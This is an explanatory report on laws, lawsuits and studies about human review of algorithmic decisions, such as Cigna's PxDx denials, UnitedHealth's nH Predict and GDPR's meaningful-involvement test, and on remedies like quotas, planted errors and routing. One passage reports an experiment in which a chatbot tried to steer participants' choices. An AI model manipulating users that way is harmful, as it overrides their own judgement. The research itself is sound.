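| Colorado | A qualified professional | Review the denial before the insurer issues it | Must weigh the patient's own clinical history |
| Georgia | A licensed health care provider | Review and approve the denial | Cannot be the sole basis |
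| Iowa | A qualified reviewer or a clinician in a similar field | Make the final decision | Can do the first review, but cannot be the sole basis |
| Utah | A reviewer | Use independent medical judgment | Insurer must disclose its use |
| Washington | A licensed physician or other health professional | Evaluate the doctor's recommendation, the medical history and the circumstances | Cannot be the sole means |

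The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, comes closest to describing how a doctor should review a denial. It bars the medical director from relying solely on recommendations "from any other source". This covers nurses as well as software, so it would apply to the "click and close" denials that former Cigna doctors described. According to a summary from the Arizona Legislature (2025), the state already required the medical director who made a denial to sign it, so the new law adds a review to the signature. An earlier draft, the House version of *House Bill 2175* (Arizona Legislature, 2025), would have banned AI from denying claims, but the final law does not mention AI.

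Texas put stricter limits on the software itself. In 2025 the Texas Legislature banned companies that review requests for care from using an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". It is unclear whether software has partly made the decision if it proposes a denial and a doctor signs it. A stricter version, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have settled this by also banning systems that suggest or recommend denials. An insurer could argue that lawmakers dropped those words because they wanted to allow recommendations. A patient could reply that the ban must still cover programs that only suggest or recommend, because the final law includes them in its definition of an automated system. The ban has exceptions for administrative support and fraud detection, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*.

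The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) also prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care. Insurers must review the software's performance at least every quarter and report whether they used it in their denials. The law took effect in October 2025, according to the bill's official record, the Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025). RISE Health describes a second Maryland law, in force since June 2026, that allows the insurance commissioner to investigate significant increases in denials. A sudden increase could be a sign of a change in software or staffing, but a steady denial rate would not show that doctors were reading the files.

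Illinois regulates a different decision, called downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. From 2028, software may flag a claim, but a person must make or review every decision to downcode it.

### Deadlines without caseload limits

The laws in Arizona, California, Maryland and Nebraska set no maximum caseload or minimum review time. Neither RISE Health nor Becker's mentions such a limit in any of the 2026 laws.

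Some states set deadlines for the insurer. In California, it has five business days to decide an ordinary request once it has the necessary information, and 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to their health. The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) allows seven days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones, and the urgent deadline will fall to 48 hours in 2028. If an insurer misses a deadline, California can fine it, and in Nebraska the treatment counts as authorised.

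Deadlines protect patients from long waits, but they can also shorten reviews. Suppose 1,000 requests need a doctor's decision this week, and the insurer's doctors have time to review 800 properly. The insurer could hire more doctors, let other staff approve more requests, or have its doctors spend a fifth less time on each case. Nebraska's law allows all three. If the insurer missed the deadline for the other 200 requests, it would have to cover them all, so it has a strong reason to decide them in time, even if its doctors review them carelessly.

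Nebraska also prohibits insurers from rewarding or penalising reviewers for the number of denials they issue or uphold. This would not rule out a score like Cigna's, which counted all of a doctor's cases, both approved and denied.

The clinician requirement generally applies only to denials. In California, other staff may approve a request. In Iowa, insurers may use AI for the first review, but a qualified person must make any denial, according to the National Law Review. Patients are unlikely to complain that nobody checked an approval, so this exemption saves time where mistakes harm them least. But it allows insurers to pay for treatment that does not help.

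California also requires a denial to give the reasons, the guidelines used and the clinical grounds, while an approval only has to name the service. This supports Cigna's argument that hurried doctors would find it quicker to approve, but not if a nurse or a program has already written the explanation.

### When a signature is enough

Suppose a doctor signs a list of 50 proposed denials without reading the files. A physician has then made each decision, as Nebraska requires. Nebraska also bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial, but an insurer could argue that the doctor's agreement was a second basis. The patient could answer that agreeing without reading adds nothing. A court would need to know what the doctor opened and for how long, but Nebraska's law does not require insurers to keep such records.

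Batch signing is harder to defend in California, where the reviewer has to consider the patient's medical history. Washington has a similar requirement, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. It is unclear how much of the history a doctor has to read. A program could condense 200 pages into two sentences, and a doctor could read them in ten seconds and claim to have considered the history. If the program left out an important test result, the doctor would have no way of noticing.

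Nebraska's rules for appeals are more demanding than its rules for first decisions. The physician who hears an appeal must consider all known clinical aspects of the case, including the relevant medical records, but the law does not list what a reviewer must consider before the first denial. If Nebraskans appeal as rarely as Medicare Advantage patients do, nearly nine in ten denials will never get the more thorough review.

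California requires an insurer's written denial to a doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible for the decision, which could discourage mass signing. One Cigna medical director signed 121,000 denials in two months. If one in 100 had led to a call, the director would have had to answer about 30 calls every working day. But few doctors may bother to call about a small bill.

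### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a lawsuit over PxDx, has tested whether a doctor's signature is enough to meet a health plan's promise that a medical director will decide questions of medical necessity. The patients' plans made this promise, and Cigna argued that it had kept it because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (March 2025). He wrote that Cigna's reading of the promise, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with the plan's plain language.

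Drozd assumed, in Cigna's favour, that the court should accept the company's reading of its plans unless that reading contradicted the plans' wording, and he found that it did.

He applied the same reasoning to California's older rule that only a clinician may deny care. The complaint alleged that doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Drozd reasoned that if this was true, the doctors could not even have overseen the algorithm. A rule about who decides can therefore imply a requirement about how they decide, at least in an extreme case. This reasoning would be much harder to apply to a doctor who took four minutes and read only a nurse's summary.

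The ruling does not establish that Cigna broke the law. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the patients have stated a plausible claim, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the patients alleged that Cigna's doctors denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied both that its decisions had violated federal benefits law and that PxDx is an algorithm.

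Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The remaining dispute is about how Cigna made its decisions, so the patients could win without showing that any denial was medically wrong. Daniel Bock won his case against a debt-collection firm on similar grounds.

The case also shows how hard it is for patients to find out whether anyone reviewed their insurance claims. Three of the six who sued, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, could not continue with their legal claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter about every PxDx denial and that these three had not received one, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Another patient, Randall Rentsch, had received a letter mentioning PxDx in 2016, but he said he did not learn that Cigna used it on his insurance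 claims until ProPublica's article in 2023. By then, it was too late for him to bring some of his legal claims.

Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the two sides filed in August. They proposed that the patients apply by 29 October 2026 to represent a larger group and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The trial date was 30 November 2027. The two sides are sharing witnesses with a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut.

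### Delay and cost

Cigna had argued that the federal law on employee benefits overrode California's rule. States can still regulate insurance, however, so Drozd considered whether the rule affected the bargain between insurers and their customers. He decided that it did, because Californians could no longer choose a lower premium in exchange for letting someone other than a clinician decide what care was necessary. He added that the rule would probably lead insurers to pay more claims.

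The nerve test that Cigna considered adding to PxDx helps explain why. An ordinary review would have cost more than the company saved by denying the test, so if a state required a thorough review of every denial, Cigna would have a reason to pay for the test instead. Patients would benefit and premiums might rise slightly, but doctors would not necessarily read any more files.

There are few estimates of what these laws cost. According to the Arizona Legislature, its budget staff could not estimate the effect of the state's law in advance.

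Insurers have not always opposed such laws. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska welcomed that state's law and credited its own partnership with hospital and medical associations. In a statement published by the California State Senate, the senator who introduced SB 1120 said the bill had no opposition when it moved to the Assembly. Insurers may have expected to change little because a clinician was already signing their denials. Nebraska's insurers may also have liked other parts of the law, such as a standard form for requests.

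Insurers argue that automation can shorten patients' waits if software handles approvals and people handle denials. In June 2025, members of AHIP, the industry's main trade association, promised that by 2027 they would give at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time when the request included all the necessary documents, and that clinicians would continue to review requests that went unapproved for clinical reasons. Patients with simple requests would wait less, but reviewers would be left with the harder cases, as in content moderation, and would need a lower quota.

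### Medicare's rules

State insurance laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, which has its own federal rules. A 2023 rule, in force since 2024, requires Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. A physician or another professional with relevant expertise must review a denial before the insurer issues it. RISE Health describes the rule as the template for the state laws.

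In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, told insurers in answer to their questions that they could use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient would need care in a nursing home. But they could not end payment because of the prediction alone, and had to reassess the patient first.

This guidance might not protect a patient whose case manager had a target like naviHealth's, because the case manager could reassess the patient and still recommend ending payment on the predicted date. CMS later considered further limits on AI for 2026 but did not adopt them, according to RISE Health.

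CMS is also testing automated screening in traditional Medicare. In a pilot called WISeR, which began in six states in January 2026, technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as some knee operations. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. But the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives them a reason to favour refusals. CMS adjusts the payments for quality, so the strength of that incentive depends partly on how well the agency detects wrongful refusals.

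Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not repeal any state law, and states have continued to pass AI laws. Laws like Arizona's may be safer from such challenges because they regulate doctors' decisions without mentioning AI. By May 2026, Congress had not passed significant legislation on AI in health care (Holland & Knight, 2026).

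### Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, Medicare Advantage patients and their families are suing over naviHealth's program, nH Predict. Federal Medicare law overrode several of their state-law claims. But Judge John Tunheim allowed them to sue for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

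This promise is looser than Cigna's, which was that a medical director would make the decision. NaviHealth's case managers included therapists such as Amber Lynch, so UnitedHealth could argue that they were clinical staff. The patients would then have to show that the program had effectively made the decision for the case managers. An insurer could also avoid future lawsuits of this kind by removing the promise from its documents, though it would still have to follow Medicare's rules.

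Evidence about how naviHealth managed its staff could therefore matter a lot. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) granted much of the patients' request for the disciplinary and performance records that UnitedHealth had withheld. UnitedHealth must produce records of performance evaluations, pay and discipline for all its post-acute care coordinators, the staff who manage care after a hospital stay. The order also covers medical directors who make recommendations about such care.

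UnitedHealth must produce records going back to November 2017. It had objected to supplying records from before July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. The court disagreed because the patients were entitled to see whether the company changed its incentives, discipline or denials after it began using the program. The records should therefore allow a comparison of the same kind of work before and after that change. The comparison will be harder to interpret than the one of patent examiners before and after a promotion, because UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 and the pandemic disrupted nursing homes in the same period.

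The court also ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the savings it expected from buying naviHealth and about how its internal AI review board oversaw nH Predict. The court denied the patients' requests for the program's source code and for the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee.

The order decides only what evidence the patients may see. To explain why the older records were relevant, the court wrote that UnitedHealth's denial rate had more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The court took that claim from the Senate report, whose figures cover admissions. It has not ruled on whether UnitedHealthcare used nH Predict for admissions.

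The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a larger group. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. As in the Cigna case, no court has found the insurer liable.

### Meaningful human involvement in Europe

European data protection law deals more directly with whether human involvement is real. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people generally have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European regulators say in their guidelines that a company cannot avoid this rule by adding a token human check. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

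The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in April 2023 to the ride-hailing company Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that employees in its risk team had reviewed the cases and had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not explained how qualified the employees were or shown that they had spoken to the drivers. In a separate judgment, the court also treated some of the penalties that Ola, another ride-hailing company, imposed on drivers as automated decisions.

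The Dutch judges expected Uber to show that its reviewers had played a meaningful part in its decisions. In the American lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth, the patients have to show that the companies' reviewers did not, although the companies hold most of the evidence. The Uber case also shows why requiring a second signature may not help, since two employees can approve by default as easily as one.

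In December 2023, the European Union's highest court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The rule could therefore apply to a company that only makes a recommendation, even if an employee at another company makes the final decision.

The United Kingdom put the test into legislation in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. In its guidance on AI, the ICO warns that a decision may count as solely automated when reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. The second condition is important because reviewers who routinely agree with a system may be right to do so.

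In its 2025 guidance on human intervention, the Dutch data protection authority also says that time pressure can undermine a review. No single minimum review time would suit every kind of decision, but a regulator could ask employers how they worked out their time budgets and compare those budgets with how long a careful check takes. In the Los Angeles debt cases, this comparison would have shown a large gap.

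## Evidence on remedies: quotas, staffing, audits and screen changes

The most direct remedy is to remove the quota. Some pharmacy chains have done this, either by choice or because they had to. Pharmacists' work resembles review because a doctor has already proposed the drug. The pharmacist can fill the prescription or stop to question it, and filling it is usually quicker.

### Removing the quota

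Walgreens, the second-largest American pharmacy chain, announced in October 2022 that it would drop task-based measures from its pharmacy staff's performance reviews. Anderson (2022), in *Walgreens cuts pharmacist performance metrics*, reported that pharmacists would still see some of their figures and the company would not say how their daily work would change. A staff shortage had shortened opening hours at thousands of its stores, so Walgreens also had a commercial reason to make the job more attractive.

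A year later, some of its pharmacy staff walked out over working conditions. Organisers estimated that the walkouts affected more than 300 of nearly 9,000 stores, while the company put the number at a dozen or fewer, according to WPR (2023). The protests suggest that workloads were still heavy in some stores, but judging the effect on errors would require error rates from the same stores before and after the change.

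Dropping a quota removes a reason to hurry but doesn't give reviewers more time. If one pharmacist has to deal with 300 prescriptions in ten hours, each gets two minutes on average, with or without a quota. But if there is no quota, the pharmacist can let the queue grow without risking a bad performance review.

California went further and banned quotas for pharmacists and pharmacy technicians at chains with 75 or more stores in the state, from January 2022. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 362* (2021) defines a quota as a fixed number or formula for judging how often an individual performs tasks or provides services. Chains may still measure a store's total revenue, which will depend heavily on one person's output if the store has only one pharmacist. According to JD Supra, a chain can also escape enforcement by proving that a violation was against its policy.

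Lawmakers cited a survey in which 83% of pharmacists said that performance metrics contributed to dispensing errors. The survey measured pharmacists' opinions, and later data have not shown whether California's ban on pharmacy quotas reduced errors. Pharmacies in the state have had to report medication errors only since September 2025, more than three years after the ban began. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Semi-Annual Report* (2026) counted 9,653 reports in the second half of 2025, but there is no comparable figure from before the ban.

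Only 1,216 of those reports included an answer to an optional question about staffing. Of these, 83% described errors that happened with regular staffing and 15.5% with less than usual. These figures do not show whether short staffing makes errors more frequent, because the reports do not give the share of hours that stores were short-staffed. If that share was 10%, errors were about two-thirds more frequent in those hours than in hours with regular staffing. If it was 25%, they were about half as frequent. "Regular" staffing may also be too low.

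Compliance is also unclear. By its 2025 review, the California Board of Pharmacy had issued 195 citations under separate powers to penalise chains for violations across their stores. Those powers cover pharmacy law in general, so the total does not show how many chains kept using quotas.

Health insurers have changed less. Cigna told Rucker and Armstrong that it was "reassessing" its use of the doctors' dashboard because of "inadvertent confusion", but did not commit to stop measuring speed.

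### More staff and smaller caseloads

An employer can drop a quota and still limit staff hours, with much the same effect. If head office allows a pharmacy 30 staff hours for every 450 prescriptions, the staff have to average 15 prescriptions per staff hour, even if nobody counts each person's output. In the Ontario College of Pharmacists' *2025 Business Pressures Survey Report* (2026), understaffing to meet labour targets was the most commonly reported difficult working condition. Only 4.9% of the province's pharmacists responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to do so.

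In California too, 91% of retail pharmacists reported insufficient staffing in a state survey completed just before the quota ban took effect, according to Healthcare Law Insights' *California Enacts First in Nation Pharmacy Medication Error Reporting Law* (2024). The state expanded its staffing requirements in 2023, according to Hinshaw's *California Expands "No Pharmacist Left Alone" Pharmacy Staffing Requirements* (2023). In its *Pharmacy Workplace Practices Survey Preliminary Analysis & Results*, the College of Pharmacists of BC, British Columbia's regulator, recommended developing a staffing standard.

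Employment offices provide better evidence. In a pilot, Germany's employment agency hired 490 extra caseworkers for 14 of its 779 offices. *Do Lower Caseloads Improve the Performance of Public Employment Services?* (Hainmueller, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) found that smaller caseloads reduced local unemployment and shortened the time people spent out of work. The offices registered more vacancies, monitored jobseekers more closely and imposed more sanctions, so smaller caseloads need not make officials more lenient. The study measured employment, so it does not show whether individual decisions became more accurate.

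Patent examination provides more direct evidence on accuracy. Examiners with more hours granted fewer weak patents, and Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination time would save more than it cost. A caseload cap also gives reviewers more time, but it lengthens the queue unless the employer hires people, simplifies the work or reduces the number of cases.

### Making agreement and disagreement equally easy

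When overriding a decision takes more work than accepting it, an employer can make overrides quicker or acceptances slower. Slowing acceptances can lead reviewers to catch fewer errors if the quota stays the same. In the earlier example with a four-minute budget, the reviewer caught 43% of errors. If every acceptance also required a one-minute explanation, the reviewer could properly check only 41% of cases and would catch about 33% of errors. Keeping the original detection rate would take nearly 4.9 minutes per case.

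That calculation assumes that writing a reason does not make people think harder, but it may. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as invented references. All 129 students in the main comparison decided on each suggestion separately, and about half also had to justify every decision, whether to accept or reject.

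| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Median time, students who rejected at least one | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Students who had to give reasons became more selective rather than rejecting more suggestions indiscriminately. The requirement added about 22 seconds per suggestion, more than an Indian content moderator has for a whole post. Many of the reasons were also superficial. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion, and a reviewer with a quota would have even more incentive to reuse a phrase.

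In another experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that a warning during the conversation reduced how often people followed the steering from 72% to 54%. A version that also required a written response to the warning had no detectable benefit, but each version had only 30 participants, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

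Asking for reasons on a random sample of acceptances would take less time than asking for reasons on all of them, but Tao and colleagues did not test this proposal. It would also leave most of the imbalance in effort between accepting and rejecting. If a reason takes a minute to write and the software asks for one after 5% of acceptances, writing reasons would add an average of three seconds to each acceptance and 60 seconds to each rejection. Sampling 5% of both would equalise the effort, but the employer would lose the explanations for most overrides. Excluding writing time from the reviewer's handle time would avoid that loss.

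Another proposal is to give each action the same number of steps. If demoting a post had taken as few steps as removing it, the audio moderator in India would have had less reason to skip posts flagged for demotion. The best evidence for this change is the labelling experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the ones they flagged. An employer could let reviewers flag an error with one click and pass the correction to a colleague, though the colleague would need time to make it.

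### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to make people think before they follow an AI's advice. One asked people to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and then let them change their answer. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

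In the experiment, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows what participants did when the AI was wrong.

| | Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
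| No AI | – | 49% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did much better on these meals. The three designs did not differ reliably, so the study does not show that deciding first works best.

Across all meals, participants chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 56% without them. The designs improved their accuracy by 19 percentage points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which implies that they did slightly worse where it was right. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) also describes forcing designs as reducing overreliance but sometimes leading people to reject good advice. This trade-off might be acceptable to an insurer that cares most about wrongful denials, but it might not suit a hospital using very accurate software.

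Reviewers can also lose the benefit of deciding first if the screen then compares their choice with the AI's. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who made a choice and then read an argument that the AI's choice was better relied on wrong advice about as much as people who saw an ordinary explanation from the start. The researchers suggest that the direct comparison was more persuasive. Employers that hide the recommendation until the reviewer has answered should therefore be careful about what the screen shows next.

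Making reviewers decide before they see the software's recommendation adds the most time where the software was supposed to save it, because they have to do the case unaided. Even the 30-second wait would take an eighth of a four-minute review. Employers could hide the recommendation in only some cases. If an unaided decision takes ten minutes instead of four, doing this for one case in ten adds 36 seconds to the average. Employers would also have a record of what reviewers think before the software influences them. But reviewers might go back to approving the recommendations in the other nine cases without checking them.

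### Planted errors with feedback

Planted errors can train reviewers to look for mistakes as well as measure how many they catch. After a reviewer decides a planted case, the software shows them whether they caught the error, along with the evidence. Airport screeners get similar feedback when they find or miss an artificial weapon.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is one reason to expect this to help. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A reviewer using accurate software is in the second situation, because errors are rare.

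Wolfe and colleagues tested a remedy in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). Short periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep looking properly when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. People mainly became more willing to report a target, not better at telling targets from other objects, so a similar programme in claims review could produce more mistaken overrides along with more correct ones. The task also differed from claims review, because searching a picture is faster than reading a medical file and the participants had no recommendation to confirm.

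Planting two errors in every 100 cases uses roughly 2% of a reviewer's time, plus the time to read the feedback. The employer has to count the planted cases towards the quota, or reviewers lose time by catching the errors. Planted errors work best against inattention and misplaced trust, but do little to help a reviewer who has no time to check more cases.

### Sending people fewer cases

Selective routing saves time by letting software decide the cases it is most likely to get right and sending people the rest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The reviewer in the earlier example, who has four minutes per case, misses 25 of them. Now suppose the software decides the 600 cases it rates most confidently and gets six wrong, while the reviewer properly checks the remaining 400, which contain the other 44 errors. If a proper check still catches 80%, the reviewer misses nine. With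 the six nobody checked, 15 errors go through instead of 25.

The objection is that six people now receive a wrong decision that no human has checked. If a hurried reviewer was approving most easy-looking cases by default, these people may have had little protection before, but the reviewer might have noticed an obvious mistake. In this example, the reviewer would still have time to check about 230 of the 600 cases the software was confident about, chosen at random. An employer could instead use the time saved to cut staff, leaving reviewers as hurried as before. The 80% figure is also optimistic if the cases that confuse the software confuse people too, as some did in the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues.

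The MASAI trial, which Lång and colleagues reported in 2023, tested a more cautious version in breast screening with more than 80,000 women. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each scan. The trial compared this with a system in which software sent most scans to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two. The new system cut readings by 44% and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under the usual one. The radiologists also saw the software's markings, so routing alone may not explain the result. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial does not support removing people from the low-risk cases.

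In insurance, automation can be limited to one outcome, as at EviCore, where software may approve requests but never deny them. Patients lose no protection when it approves their requests. Automating only one outcome would be dangerous in asylum or bail cases if that outcome were refusal or detention.

### Longer reviews and longer waits

Most of these remedies take reviewers' time, and applicants wait longer if the employer does not make up that time. In the office described earlier, which receives 600 new cases a day, five reviewers could properly check 525. If they kept to that pace, 1,500 cases would be waiting after 20 working days. After 250 working days there would be 18,750, and a new applicant would wait about seven weeks. A sixth reviewer would raise capacity to 630 cases a day and stop the backlog from growing.

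Waiting for a decision can also do harm. In *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015) studied applicants for American disability insurance, who usually have to limit their work while they wait. The agency assigned applicants to examiners more or less at random, and those with slower examiners worked and earned less for years afterwards. Cigna likewise defended its pace to Rucker and Armstrong by pointing out that requests for advance approval are often time-sensitive, which is true of a patient waiting for surgery.

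An employer can limit this harm by reserving the longer review for requests heading for denial. Another ten minutes of reading may help those patients a great deal, while patients with a clear approval gain nothing from waiting for someone to write a justification. If 10% of requests are heading for denial, the extra ten minutes add an average of one minute per request.
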